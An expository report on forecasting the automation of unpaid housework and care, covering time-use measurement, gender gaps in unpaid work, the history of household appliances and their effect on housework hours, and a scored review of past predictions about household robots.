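# Forecasting the automation of unpaid housework and care by AI and robots

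## Unpaid work, how it is measured, and what an automation forecast claims

Unpaid work is the housework and care that people do without pay for their own household or family and could in principle pay someone else to do. Housework includes cooking, cleaning, laundry, shopping and household paperwork. Care work means looking after someone, such as by feeding a child, helping with homework or taking an elderly parent to the doctor. Adults in rich countries spend nearly as much time on unpaid work as on their paid jobs, and women do most of the unpaid work.

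Forecasts of how much unpaid work machines will take over are fairly new. In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, and a large literature on paid jobs followed. *The future(s) of unpaid work* (Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 2023) provided some of the first forecasts for the home, based on a panel of 65 AI experts in Britain and Japan. Such forecasts are usually percentages of the minutes that people report in time-use surveys, so it helps to know what those minutes include.

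### The third-party criterion

The standard test for unpaid work, which economists call the third-party criterion, goes back to the economist Margaret Reid's *Economics of Household Production* (1934). An unpaid activity counts as work if the household could hand it to a paid worker or replace it with something from the market. Cooking dinner counts because a cook or a ready meal could replace it, but eating, sleeping, exercising and watching television don't, because nobody can do them for someone else. Whether the person enjoys the activity makes no difference, so gardening and playing with one's own child are both work, because a gardener or a nanny could do them.

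Statistics offices still use the test. The Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) applies it in *13 key details about unpaid care and modelling sex and age* to decide whether an act of care adds to production in the economy. The *Household Satellite Account, UK*, from Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS), includes childcare, adult care, cooking, gardening, home repair and transport. It values unpaid household services in 2024 at the equivalent of 52% of GDP.

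Wood (1997), in *The First World/Third Party Criterion*, objected that the criterion makes the market the standard for work done outside it, and so marginalizes some of that work. This worry seems especially fair for forecasts. A sick child may want one particular parent, and an hour of a childminder's time is at best a rough substitute. Under the criterion the two hours are interchangeable, so a forecaster who starts from it makes that assumption before considering automation.

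The line between housework and care is also less firm than the definitions suggest. A parent who makes soup for herself and a toddler is doing both. American statisticians always count food preparation as a household activity, whoever it is for. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Update to measuring unpaid care in the Labour Account* (2026) counts half the hours of gardening, home repairs and car care as childcare if a child of 14 or under lives in the home. The bureau chose 50% as a midpoint because its surveys cannot separate what people do for the child from what they do for themselves. So when a forecaster reports that care is harder to automate than housework, part of the difference depends on how tasks were classified.

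### What a time diary records and what it misses

Most figures on hours of unpaid work come from time diaries, which are survey records of what people did during a day. For the 2025 edition of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS)'s annual *American Time Use Survey* (2026), interviewers telephoned about 6,100 people aged 15 or over, once each, and took them through the previous day in order, from 4 a.m. to 4 a.m. They asked how long each activity lasted and, for most activities, where the person was and who else was there. Coders then gave every activity a six-digit code. *Time use in the UK* (ONS, 2023) uses an online diary with ten-minute slots, which people fill in for one weekday and one weekend day.

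Diaries leave less room for flattering guesses than asking people how many hours a week they clean, because the entries for each day have to add up to 24 hours. Hertog, Fukuda and colleagues (2023), in *The future of unpaid work*, cite a small British study that found diaries very reliable for domestic work. They want the same check done in Japan, where men may leave housework out of their diaries because they see it as unmanly, and women may feel pressure to put more in.

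Diaries are much worse at capturing time when people do two things at once. The American interviewer asks which activity was the "main" one and, if the person cannot say, records the one mentioned first. The only simultaneous activity BLS also collects is the care of children under 13. In 2025, adults in households with a child under 13 averaged 5.1 hours a day with a child in their care while they did something else, most often leisure (1.9 hours) or household activities (1.2 hours). This total excludes time when the children were asleep. Adults living with a child under 6 averaged 2.3 hours a day of childcare as their main activity.

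Other surveys also find that people do much of their care work while doing something else. In ABS's *How Australians use their time* (2026), 23% of people had supervised a child during another activity on their diary day in 2024, for an average of 7 hours 8 minutes. *Unseen Efforts* (2026), a working paper on care in the United States, counts care as both a main and a secondary activity and estimates 2.5 hours a day for women and 1.6 for men in 2024, roughly three times the estimate from main activities alone. The British diary has room for up to five secondary activities, but ONS leaves them out of its published estimates.

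Time-use diaries count household planning only when it is a person's main activity. Americans averaged 0.14 hours a day, about eight minutes, on household and personal organization and planning in 2025, according to BLS's *Time spent in detailed primary activities and percent of the civilian population*. Women averaged about eleven minutes and men about five. If a parent works out the week's meals on the drive home, the diary records only the driving. This makes it hard to say how much time an AI assistant for household planning could save, because most of the planning it would help with is missing from the baseline.

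Leaving supervision out of time diaries can also make a forecast overstate how much freedom automation gives a parent. Suppose a robot takes over an hour of laundry from a parent whose toddler is playing in the next room. The diary then shows an hour less housework, and a forecaster can count an hour saved, but the parent still can't leave the house. Adding the supervision hours to the total doesn't fix this, because they overlap with cooking, television and paid work, and the day would add up to more than 24 hours.

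### How many hours, and whose

Even with those gaps, the totals are very large. Hertog and colleagues cite the sociologist Jonathan Gershuny's estimate that working-age adults in high-income countries average 250 to 300 minutes of paid work and 180 to 250 minutes of unpaid work a day. In the UK, unpaid work makes up about 43% of the time people aged 15 to 64 spend on work and study, according to Lehdonvirta and colleagues.

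In the American figures for 2025, unpaid and paid work are closer still, at 3.32 hours a day each. The unpaid total consists of household activities (1.99 hours), purchasing (0.69), care for household members (0.49) and care for people outside the household (0.15). The paid total includes work-related activities. The match is partly luck. The averages include weekends and cover everyone aged 15 or over, including retired people. Purchasing also includes a few minutes of activities that fail Reid's test, such as going to one's own medical appointments. Women averaged 3.92 hours unpaid and 2.84 paid, and men 2.69 unpaid and 3.82 paid, so women's combined total was about a quarter of an hour longer.

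*Unpaid work in Europe* (Yanatma, 2025) reports figures from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, that show women in 23 countries doing two hours more unpaid work a day than men. The table lists these figures alongside national surveys.

| Place and year | Whose average | Women | Men | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2025 | Everyone aged 15+ | 3 h 55 min | 2 h 41 min | BLS, summed as above |
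| United Kingdom, 2023 | Adults, volunteering included | 3 h 37 min | 2 h 43 min | ONS |
| 23 European countries, years vary | OECD figures | 4 h 22 min | 2 h 21 min | Yanatma |
| Sweden | OECD figures | 3 h 40 min | 2 h 51 min | Yanatma |
| Turkey | OECD figures | 5 h 5 min | 1 h 8 min | Yanatma |
| Japan, 2016 | Ages 20–59, weekdays | 4 h 52 min | 53 min | Hertog and colleagues |
| Australia, 2024 | Only people who did some that day, volunteering included | 4 h 53 min | 3 h 52 min | ABS |

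The table shows a gap between women and men in every row, but it can't support much more than that. Ranking countries from it would be a mistake. The OECD's *Time Use Database* comes with a warning that survey design, the number of diary days and how activities are classified can all affect comparisons, and the rows also differ in who they cover.

The measured gap between women's and men's unpaid work depends on whether the average includes people who did none. The *Time Use Survey* (2025) from India's National Statistics Office counts only people who did some unpaid domestic work that day, and gives 289 minutes a day for women and 88 for men in 2024. But 81.5% of women did some, compared with only 27.1% of men. The South First's *Unpaid labour* averages over everyone, which gives 236 minutes for women and 24 for men. With the same data, women do about three times as much as men by the first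 average and about ten times as much by the second.

The usual worldwide reference is a 2018 report by the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. It found that women averaged 4 hours 25 minutes of unpaid care work a day and men 1 hour 23 minutes, according to The Swaddle's *ILO Report Clarifies the Gendered Burden of Unpaid Carework Around the World*. The ILO includes housework in "unpaid care work". UN Women's *Care* (2024) gives a newer ratio, with women and girls spending more than 2.5 times as many hours on this work as men. The figure of 16 billion hours a day calls for caution, because UN Women's *What is unpaid care work and how does it power the economy* (2025) attributes it to women alone, whereas in the ILO's estimate it is roughly the total for both sexes.

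### Feasibility, adoption and time saved

A prediction that "46% of cooking will be automated" could mean three things. It could mean that machines will be technically able to do 46% of the work, regardless of what they cost or whether anyone buys them. It could mean that 46% of households will use the technology for cooking. Or it could mean, as most readers probably assume, that people will spend 46% less time on cooking, even after counting the time they spend running and correcting the machine.

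Published forecasts mostly concern feasibility. Lehdonvirta and colleagues asked their experts what percentage of the time now spent on a task "can be automated" in five and ten years, and told them to consider only technical feasibility. They state that the answers are estimates of what will be technically possible, not predictions of what will happen. Hertog and colleagues convert feasibility into hours by multiplying the minutes people now spend on a task by one minus an automation score, a number from 0 to 1 for how open the task is to automation. This in effect assumes that every household automates as much as it can and that the machines need no attention. They acknowledge that the result is a potential, and that culture and gender norms will shape what households do.

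A later website from the same project, at Nihon University in Tokyo, also accounts for whether households want the technology. It multiplies the experts' feasibility figures by the share of people who said they would consider using the technology at home, from surveys of 24,727 people in Japan and 11,695 in the UK. This is an improvement, but people who would consider using a hypothetical machine may never own one, and the calculation still omits the new work.

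Putting all the pieces together gives:

*average time saved = (minutes on the task × share a machine can do × share of households using it) − (new work in each adopting household × share of households using it)*

If households spend 60 minutes a day cooking and a machine can do 46% of that work, it takes over 27.6 minutes in each household that uses it. Those households also spend 5 minutes a day loading, cleaning and correcting the machine, so each saves 22.6 minutes. If 30% of households use it, the average saving across all households is 6.8 minutes a day. A headline about this machine could therefore give the share of cooking time as 46% (feasible to automate), 38% (saved by users) or 11% (saved across the population).

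The 30% and the 5 minutes are illustrative, but the 46% is a score that Hertog and colleagues took from a study of Japanese occupations. Their two other sources put cooking at 80% and 62%, which would raise the average saving to about 13 and 10 minutes. Doubling adoption to 60% while keeping the 46% score would raise it to about 14 minutes, so in this example doubling the number of users matters about as much as moving from the lowest score to the highest.

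The new work a machine creates cancels a larger share of the time it saves when the task is short. If the task takes 10 minutes instead of 60 and everything else stays the same, the machine does 4.6 minutes of the work but creates 5 minutes of new work, so its owners lose time.

The formula's simplifications could make the estimate too high or too low. It assumes that adopting households spend the same 60 minutes cooking as everyone else. If the people who buy the machine are keen cooks who spend 90 minutes, the average saving is about 11 minutes, and if they spend 30, it is under 3. The formula also holds the amount of cooking fixed, although a household with a machine might start to make more elaborate meals. Time diaries can also miss the new work, since a person who occasionally checks on a robot during a film will report watching a film.

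Researchers use three main kinds of evidence in this calculation: expert elicitation, exposure indices and robot performance data. Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting numerical forecasts from people chosen for their knowledge. It sometimes takes the form of a Delphi survey, in which anonymous experts see the group's answers and may revise their own. An exposure index scores many occupations or tasks by how far a technology could do or assist them. Robot performance data show how often machines in laboratories or homes finish a task, how long they take, and how often a human has to step in, either in person or by teleoperation (controlling the robot from a distance). Researchers mostly use elicitation and indices to estimate the feasibility share. The minutes of new work are hard to estimate without observing a robot in a home.

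## Household appliances and hours of housework in the twentieth century

In the first half of the twentieth century, electricity, washing machines, vacuum cleaners and convenience food reached most American homes. Women kept time diaries for researchers from the 1920s onward, which makes this the best-documented earlier case of household automation. Researchers still disagree about how much time the machines saved. Much of the disagreement comes from choices, such as whose hours to count, that anyone forecasting the effect of robots also has to make.

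### What the machines did and what advertisers promised

According to the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan's *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home* (1976), the share of American dwellings with electricity rose quickly, from 24.3% in 1917 to about four-fifths by 1930. In a 1929 survey of 100 Ford employees, 98 had an electric iron at home and 49 had a washing machine. Gas and oil stoves replaced coal stoves, so nobody had to carry fuel in or ashes out. Canned food, breakfast cereal and pancake mix made cooking easier. Middle-class wives in Muncie, Indiana, rarely canned food at home, a job that had taken their mothers most of the summer and autumn.

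The first machines still needed a lot of attention. A 1920s washing machine couldn't run through its cycle alone or spin clothes dry, so someone had to stand by to start and stop it, add soap and feed the wet clothes through a wringer. Vacuum cleaners were heavy. *Less Work For Mother?*, Cowan's later article in the magazine *Invention & Technology*, describes a home economist who strapped a metabolism meter to a student and found that vacuuming a carpet took more energy than sweeping it with a hard broom, although vacuuming left the carpet cleaner.

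Advertisers promised less effort and more free time. *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery*, by the sociologist Allison Daminger, collects slogans such as "Wash without work". *The 20th Century Housewife and Beyond* (Her Half of History, 2022) quotes an advertisement for electricity that told mothers the time they spent sweeping belonged to their children. General Electric claimed in 1918 that a vacuum cleaner was better than a maid because it didn't quit, get drunk or ask for higher wages. Reformers who wrote advice for housewives made similar claims, sometimes with figures. One writer in the *Ladies' Home Journal* estimated in 1908 that getting rid of the coal stove halved kitchen cleaning.

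By the 1950s many sociologists assumed that industry had taken over so much of the household's work that wives had very little left to do. Cowan set out to refute this standard account.

### What time diaries recorded

The main early time diaries come from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). In 1926 Hildegarde Kneeland, who worked on the studies, reported that more than 2,000 homemakers had recorded how they spent each day of a typical week. They averaged slightly over 51 hours of homemaking, and a third of them did more than 56. Most of the homemakers were middle-class women from farms and villages.

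In *Time Spent in Housework* (Scientific American, 1974), the sociologist Joann Vanek compared the published tables from these diaries with surveys from later decades. Women with paid jobs did less housework than women had 50 years earlier, but women without paid jobs did just as much. Vanek's dissertation put the average for women without paid jobs at 53 hours a week from 1920 to 1970. Even the time spent on laundry, where the machines had changed the most, rose from 5.8 hours a week in 1925 to 6.2 in 1964, according to Invention & Technology.

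Hours fell a lot after that. *45-Year Trends in Women's Use of Time and Household Management Energy Expenditure* (Archer, Shook and colleagues, 2013) used American diaries from 1965 to 2010 to measure time spent cooking, washing up, doing laundry and cleaning. Women aged 19 to 64 spent 12.4 fewer hours a week on these tasks in 2010 than in 1965. The fall was 6.8 hours for employed women and 16.6 for women without jobs, the group whose hours had seemed not to change in Vanek's data.

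In *Housework now takes much less time*, Gershuny and Harms (2016) analysed the original USDA diaries, many of which survive in the US National Archives, whereas Vanek had only the published tables. Gershuny and Harms compared farm and village women of the 1920s with rural women in modern surveys, over a span of 85 years, and concluded that Vanek was wrong and that housework time had fallen substantially.

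*Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (Ramey, 2009) estimates hours for the whole population, including men. No early survey covered everyone, so Ramey linked diary studies of particular groups to recent national surveys. In these estimates, the weekly hours of women of prime working age fell by about 6 between 1900 and 1965, and by another 12 between 1965 and 2005. Men of the same age did 13 more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900. Average hours per person across the whole population rose by about two a week, according to Daminger's summary.

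In Ramey's figures, prime-age women's housework fell by about 18 hours a week over the century. Two-thirds of that fall came after 1965, when most American homes already had a washing machine and a vacuum cleaner.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement is about which women to count. Vanek's finding that hours stayed roughly constant applies to women without paid jobs, and fewer and fewer women fitted that description. Cowan gives 50 to 60 hours of housework a week for full-time housewives and 35 for women with full-time jobs, and says that 24.8% of married women were in the labour force in 1950 and 50.1% in 1980. If housewives do 55 hours and employed wives 35, the average over all wives falls from about 50 hours to 45 as employment rises from a quarter to a half, even if appliances save no time and neither group's hours change. The makeup of the group who stay at home may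 also change, for example if more of them have small children.

The choice of tasks affects the estimate at least as much. Daminger reads the research as showing that cooking, dishwashing and laundry clearly took less time by the end of the century, while shopping and especially childcare took more. A study of core chores will therefore find a large saving of time, but including all unpaid work makes the saving smaller. Ramey included all unpaid work, while Archer and colleagues counted only core chores.

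The 1920s diaries came mostly from the countryside, but by the 1960s most American women lived in towns, which further complicates the comparison. Gershuny and Harms avoid this problem by comparing only rural women, although this does not show what happened in the cities.

All of these studies also use the year as a proxy for appliance ownership. More homes had washing machines in 1965 than in 1925, but the studies don't record which of the women in the diaries owned one. Bittman, Rice and Wajcman (2004), in *Appliances and their impact*, avoided this problem by using the 1997 Australian Time Use Survey, which combined diaries with a list of each household's appliances. They found that owning an appliance rarely went with less unpaid work for women and sometimes went with more.

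Gershuny (2004), in *Domestic equipment does not increase domestic work*, replied that differences between households at one moment are poor evidence of how people change over time. A family of five is more likely to buy a tumble dryer than a couple who eat out and send their shirts to the cleaner. The family will do more laundry than the couple, but it might do even more without the dryer. Researchers can adjust for the number of children, but adjusting for how much a family cares about clean clothes is much harder.

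This objection seems right, and it limits what the Australian result can show. But comparisons across years are also limited, because family size, women's employment, house size and the use of ready meals all changed along with the machines. None of these four studies follows the same households before and after they buy an appliance, which would be the natural test.

### Cowan's explanation

Cowan's *More Work for Mother* (1983) is the best-known attempt to explain why housewives stayed as busy as before even though machines saved so much labour. It starts with how households divided chores long before they had electricity.

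In a household with an open hearth, men cut the firewood and took grain to the mill, and children helped fetch and carry. Iron stoves burned less wood, and shops sold flour already milled, but these changes mostly saved the labour of men and children. Women still did the cooking, and with a stove and fine white flour, families could expect several dishes at a meal, as well as cakes and yeast bread that took longer to make.

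American housewives lost much of their help in the early twentieth century. The number of household servants in the United States fell from about 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, even as the number of homes grew. Unmarried daughters and aunts who had done unpaid housework took jobs in town. Many families, including some poor ones, had paid a laundress or sent their washing to a commercial laundry. Once they owned an electric washer, washing at home seemed cheaper because nobody paid the housewife. She then did the part of the work that the machine could not do, which someone outside the family had done before.

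According to Cowan, families may have bought machines because servants were scarce, or let servants go because they had machines, and probably both happened.

Standards of cleanliness also rose. Men gave up detachable collars and cuffs, so the whole shirt had to go into the wash. Housewives began to change both sheets every week instead of moving the top sheet to the bottom and adding one clean one. Earlier generations had beaten their rugs twice a year, but families with vacuum cleaners cleaned theirs weekly or even daily, and moved to larger homes with more carpet.

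A small example shows how this can cancel a saving. Suppose that a household washes 4 loads a week and each takes 60 minutes of someone's attention, or 4 hours in all. A new machine cuts this to 30 minutes a load. If the household still washes 4 loads, it saves 2 hours a week. If it starts to wash 8 loads, it spends 4 hours, exactly as before. In general:

*new time ÷ old time = (new minutes per load ÷ old minutes per load) × (new loads ÷ old loads)*

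If a machine halves the time each load takes and the household goes from 4 loads to 8, it spends as long on laundry as before (½ × 2 = 1). A time diary would show no change, although the machine works and the family has twice as many clean clothes. If the household settles on 6 loads, laundry takes ¾ of the original time, and the household keeps half of the possible saving. Cowan thinks something like this happened on a larger scale, and writes that by the 1980s the average American housewife washed about ten times as much laundry, by weight, as her mother had, though that figure is hard to check.

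The last part of the argument is that housewives took on new tasks. As families bought cars, shops stopped delivering and doctors stopped visiting, so housewives drove to the shops and the surgery. They also drove their children to lessons. A time-use expert whom Cowan quotes estimated in 1974 that women spent about a full working day each week on the road and in stores, compared with under two hours in the 1920s. Mothers had fewer children, but experts now told them to sterilize bottles, weigh babies and study child psychology. Cowan suggests that advertisers encouraged this extra work by making women feel guilty about scuffed shoes and germs behind the sink.

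### Objections to Cowan

Some parts of this account are much better supported than others. Cowan says that standards probably rose but that this is impossible to prove, because few people recorded how often they changed their sheets. Cowan calls the role of advertisers "simply a hypothesis". Much of the evidence for the 1920s comes from magazines for middle-class women, which show what editors and advertisers expected of readers and may be a poor guide to what readers did.

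The loss of servants also can't explain much about the average home. Cowan's own figures imply one servant for every 11 households in 1910 and one for every 17 in 1920. Even if some servants worked for several families, most housewives had no servant to lose. The argument is stronger for laundry, which more families paid someone else to do.

Cowan also cites comparisons of farm and town households. In Oregon in 1928, wives in 288 farm families averaged 61 hours of housework a week and wives in 154 town families averaged 63.4, although town homes were more likely to have electricity. A Bryn Mawr College study after the Second World War found a wider gap, with about 61 hours on farms and 81 in large cities. These figures count against the idea that modern conveniences had left wives idle, but they share the weakness that Gershuny found in the Australian study. Farm and town wives differed in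 more than their appliances, since farm wives who also looked after hens and a dairy had less time for housework.

The fall in hours since 1965 is the most serious difficulty for Cowan's explanation. If standards and new tasks always rose to fill the time, core housework should not have dropped by 16.6 hours a week among women without jobs. Her explanation may still hold for the decades before, when the machines were new. Bowden and Offer's *Household Appliances and the Use of Time* (1994) gives one explanation for the change. It argues that appliances in Britain and the United States did not shorten housework until television gave people something they would rather do. On this view, a machine lets people stop work sooner, but they do so only when they have a better use for the time.

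Appliances may also stop yielding further time savings. According to Hertog and colleagues, appliances reduced domestic work in Britain and Japan as they spread up to the late 1970s, but have reduced it only slightly since the 1980s.

### Robot vacuum cleaners

Robot vacuum cleaners could provide a more recent test because millions of homes have them, but good measurements of the time they save seem to be missing. Hertog and colleagues report worldwide sales of 18.6 million household service robots, such as robot vacuums and mops, in 2019. Vrain, Bieser and Wilson note in *How home automation reshapes household time use and energy demand* that there is little evidence on automation in the home, and theirs is one of the few studies to follow households over time. *Lessons Learned from Robotic Vacuum Cleaners Entering in the Home Ecosystem* covers seven robots and nine households, but its subject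 is how well the robots clean and fit into the home.

The poster *Energy Demand Detectives* describes an Oxford trial in which participants kept a diary of floor cleaning for four weeks, then received a robot vacuum and kept the diary for another four. Total floor-cleaning time increased greatly during the month with the robot. This total apparently includes the robot's running time, so it doesn't show whether people themselves spent more or less time cleaning. The increase does suggest that floors got more cleaning than before, much as carpets did after the first vacuum cleaners.

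While the robot ran, people in the trial prepared food in seven households, did other chores in six, worked in five and had some leisure in four. In three households they cleaned floors themselves, and in three they supervised the robot. Participants also described less mental stress, which a count of minutes would not measure. But the trial lasted only a month, and people who have just received a robot and a list of weekly tasks to try with it may use it more than they would a year later. Estimating the minutes saved would require a larger and longer study with a comparison group.

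### What a forecaster can learn from appliances

Forecasting the time saved by automation requires forecasting how much cleaning, washing and cooking people will want. If a machine halves the minutes per load of laundry, a household loses the whole saving once it washes twice as much, whereas it would have to wash ten times as much if the machine removed 90% of the minutes. Rising standards are therefore much more likely to cancel the time saved by partial automation than by nearly complete automation, provided that the machine also does the sorting, folding and putting away.

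A robot's effect on unpaid work also depends on who does the work now. A family that replaces its weekly cleaner with a robot may end up with more unpaid work, because someone in the family has to do whatever the robot can't. The same robot would save time for a family that already cleans its own floors.

Forecasters who look only at machines for existing chores may miss the largest changes. Cowan thinks nursing the sick may once have been the most time-consuming part of housework, when measles meant a month in bed and pneumonia perhaps six months. Vaccines and antibiotics removed most of this nursing. Cars added hours of driving that hardly anyone had counted as housework.

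The diaries also suggest a rough limit on how fast housework can fall. Between 1965 and 2010 it fell by 12.4 hours a week, or about 106 minutes a day, which is about 24 minutes a day per decade. That fall reflects the combined effect of machines, ready meals, smaller families, paid jobs and lower standards of cleaning. A forecast that AI and robots will cut women's core housework by an hour a day within ten years assumes a fall two and a half times as fast.

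## Predictions of household robots from the 1960s to 2020, checked against events

Since at least the 1960s, forecasters have predicted when household robots would wash the dishes, make the beds and take out the rubbish. Most of the predicted dates have now passed, and almost none of the robots arrived on time. Only the robot vacuum cleaner has sold in large numbers, so whether several predictions were correct depends on whether it counts as a household robot.

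### Nine predictions and their outcomes

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) asked panels of experts for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, when they expected future developments to happen. The automation panel's list included "widespread use of robot services" for collecting refuse, inspecting sewers and working as "household slaves". In 1966 the BBC showed viewers Able Mabel, a robot maid by the British engineer Meredith Thring. According to Bartneck (2022), the BBC predicted that creating a machine that could do all the household chores and walk the dog would take £1 million and ten years. Time's 1960s essay *The Futurists* predicted that household robots in 2000 would wash dishes, dispose of garbage, vacuum rugs, wash windows and cut the grass.

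The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that robots would do household chores by 2019, according to the Taipei Times (2023). In the mid-2000s the South Korean government predicted that every household would own a robot by 2020, as the South China Morning Post's *I, robot* reported.

Some later forecasts were more modest. In a 2014 survey of technology experts, published on the Elon University website, Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, expected household robots to become more common by 2025. The market research firm Juniper Research forecast that over 1 in 10 American households would own a "consumer robot" by 2020, up from under 1 in 25 at the time (Siegel 2015, *Robots to reside in more than 1 in 10 American households*). The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, published a list of predictions with dates attached on 1 January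 2018. The latest scores are in Brooks (2026), *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

Bill Gates's 2007 article "A Robot in Every Home" is probably better known than any of these predictions, but it includes no target year, so nobody can check it against events.

| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Test of success | Outcome if a robot vacuum counts | Outcome if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
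| RAND panel, 1964 | "Widespread use of robot services", household work included | Between 1979 and 1990 | Robots do chores in many homes | Too early | Wrong |
| BBC, 1966 | A robot maid that does all the chores | 1976 | One working machine | Wrong | Wrong |
| Time, 1960s | Robots wash dishes and windows, dispose of garbage, vacuum and mow | 2000 | Homes use robots for all five chores | Wrong in 2000, though robots now vacuum and mow | Wrong in 2000, though robots now mow |
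| Kurzweil, 1999 | Robots do our household chores | 2019 | Robots do most chores in ordinary homes | Wrong, except for floors | Wrong |
| South Korean government, mid-2000s | At least one robot in every household | 2020 | Nearly all households own one | Wrong, but by less | Wrong |
| Cerf, 2014 | Household robots "becoming more common" | 2025 | More homes own one than in 2014 | Right | Unclear |
| Juniper Research, 2015 | A consumer robot in over 1 in 10 US households | 2020 | Share of households that own one | Probably right | Almost certainly wrong |
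| Brooks, 2018 | No laboratory demonstration of a robot that can get around "just about any US home" | Before 2026 | No such demonstration by the end of 2025 | Right | Right |
| Brooks, 2018 | No robot that gives older people physical help with several tasks | Before 2028 | No such robot in use by the end of 2027 | Right so far | Right so far |

### Whether a vacuum cleaner counts

The South Korean goal shows how much the definition of a household robot matters. United Press International reported in *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) that the government would test five types of wheeled robots, at $1,000 to $2,000 each, before trying to put one in every home. The information minister said the robots could be that cheap because most of their software would run elsewhere on the network, according to We Make Money Not Art's *In 2020, every Korean household will have a robot*. They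 would clean rooms, monitor the home and read books to children. Tom's Hardware's *South Korea wants to place a robot in every home* says the country wanted robots that could do "much more" than a Roomba.

But the South China Morning Post illustrated the same prediction with Samsung's first consumer robot, a disc-shaped vacuum cleaner already on sale for 800,000 won. If that machine counts, the government was forecasting the spread of an existing appliance, which is much easier to get right. The forecast still failed, because "every household" includes homes that don't want one. In 2020 the government planned to support the distribution of 1,500 robots in manufacturing and in services such as caregiving (Moon, 2020, *Government Supports Distribution of 1,500 Robots for Manufacturing and Service Industries*). That number excludes robots people bought for themselves, but it is tiny compared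 with South Korea's roughly 20 million households.

The Juniper forecast is probably right if vacuum cleaners count as robots. One in ten American households was about 13 million homes in 2020. That many robots is plausible, since it equals only about eight months of worldwide sales at the 2019 rate, which Hertog and colleagues put at 18.6 million household service robots a year. If vacuum cleaners don't count, it is hard to see what the 13 million robots could have been. Siegel asked in 2015 what the robots would look like and "what will they really do", which can't be determined from the headline figure.

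The choice of definition matters less for unpaid work than for scoring the forecasts. A robot vacuum doesn't cook, do laundry or look after children, so even a perfect forecast of how many homes own one would be a poor guide to hours of housework.

### The RAND panel of 1964

Gordon and Helmer used the Delphi method, which forecasters still use, so the weaknesses of their study still matter. They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Over half of those 82 were RAND staff or consultants. Each of the six panels went through four rounds about two months apart and averaged 14.5 replies per round. The organizers also asked for reasons on disputed questions.

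A chart of the results lists developments in order of their median date. Robot services fall between automatic decision-making in management (1979) and a machine that scores above 150 on IQ tests (1990). So the median panellist gave widespread robot services an even chance of arriving by some year between 1979 and 1990.

Gordon and Helmer also asked panellists for the year by which they were 90% confident a development would happen. It was typically 1.8 times as far away as the year by which they saw an even chance. If this ratio held for robot services, the panel would have been 90% confident of seeing them by some year between about 1991 and 2011. Robot vacuum cleaners were on sale by 2011, but no robot did anything like a servant's range of chores, so the panel's forecast was too early even if judged by the 90% dates.

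But the same report includes household robots in its sketch of the world in 2100, while its sketch of 2000 mentions only "many menial robot services". Gordon and Helmer don't explain the difference. A defender of the forecast can therefore answer critics who quote the date on the chart by pointing to 2100, which is still 74 years away.

The question was also badly framed because it combined homes, sewers and refuse collection, so robots working only in sewers would partly satisfy it. Gordon and Helmer admitted that perhaps most of their questions were ambiguous, and that they had sometimes asked for a single date for a gradual change. Clearer wording seems to have helped with another question. After they explained what it would mean for a machine to "comprehend" an IQ test, the middle half of the answers covered 16 years instead of 40.

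Over the rounds, the spread of the automation panel's answers to a typical repeated question shrank by about a quarter. But experts can agree and still be wrong. *Should we trust the oracle* (1977) asked contributors to a 1969 Delphi forecast to review their predictions. The forecasts were over-optimistic, and many contributors had become thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

### Brooks's predictions of 2018

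Brooks gave earliest dates for a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture: 2026 for a laboratory demonstration, 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one. This is a much better format than RAND's because it separates technical feasibility from price, with nine years between the earliest dates for a demonstration and an affordable product.

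In mid-2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated such a robot in a laboratory, and that the two product dates were "in real danger", meaning they might be too optimistic. A delay can't make them false, however, because "no earlier than 2030" will still be true if the robot arrives in 2060, or never. Brooks has been right to doubt people who expected capable home robots within a few years, but his record is much weaker evidence about when the robots will come.

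He also scores his own predictions, and he marked the one about physical help for older people correct 18 months before it was due, because he knew of no robot that could reliably do even one of the tasks, such as getting someone out of bed. That seems fair. The other prediction sets a demanding test with "just about any US home", since a robot that worked well in half of American homes would fail it but could still take over a lot of housework.

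In scoring driverless taxis, Brooks now counts services in which remote staff can step in, although he originally meant taxis with no human help. Home robots will raise a similar scoring problem. A robot teleoperated part of the time would leave the household with less to do, but would shift part of the work to a person somewhere else.

Even a robot that works will take time to spread. Brooks argues that technologies such as domestic electricity needed over 50 years of large-scale deployment to reshape the economy. Robots may reach individual households sooner than that. By Cowan's figures, after a slow start, the share of American homes with electricity rose from about a quarter to about four-fifths in 13 years.

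### Whether the errors run one way

None of the nine predictions proved too cautious, and every date in the table for robots that do general housework was too early. These nine are a poor sample, so they do not show that forecasts of robots are always too optimistic. People remember Able Mabel because it is funny. A prediction in 1966 that there would be no robot maids by 2000 would have been right, but magazines rarely reprint predictions of that kind.

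Forecasters seldom correct this bias. According to *How accurate are your forecasts* (2009), futurists have little incentive to review old forecasts, many of which are confidential because they belong to clients. Publishers who do review their forecasts may pick the successes, as in Kiplinger's *Our Greatest Tech Forecasts of the Last 90 Years*.

A better test is to score every item on a list drawn up in advance. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate.

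In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) compared this result with Kahn and Wiener's confidence in their forecasts. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the forecasts, which is ambiguous. They also listed "less likely" innovations on which they would bet at even money, give or take a factor of five, which implies probabilities between 17% and 83%. If they thought the first 100 innovations were more likely than that, they must have given each more than an 83% chance, but fewer than half came true.

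Muehlhauser adds that many of the forecasts were vague, and that nobody at the time asked other experts how likely they thought the same innovations were. Without such estimates, it is hard to tell how difficult the forecasts were, and so whether 45% is a good score.

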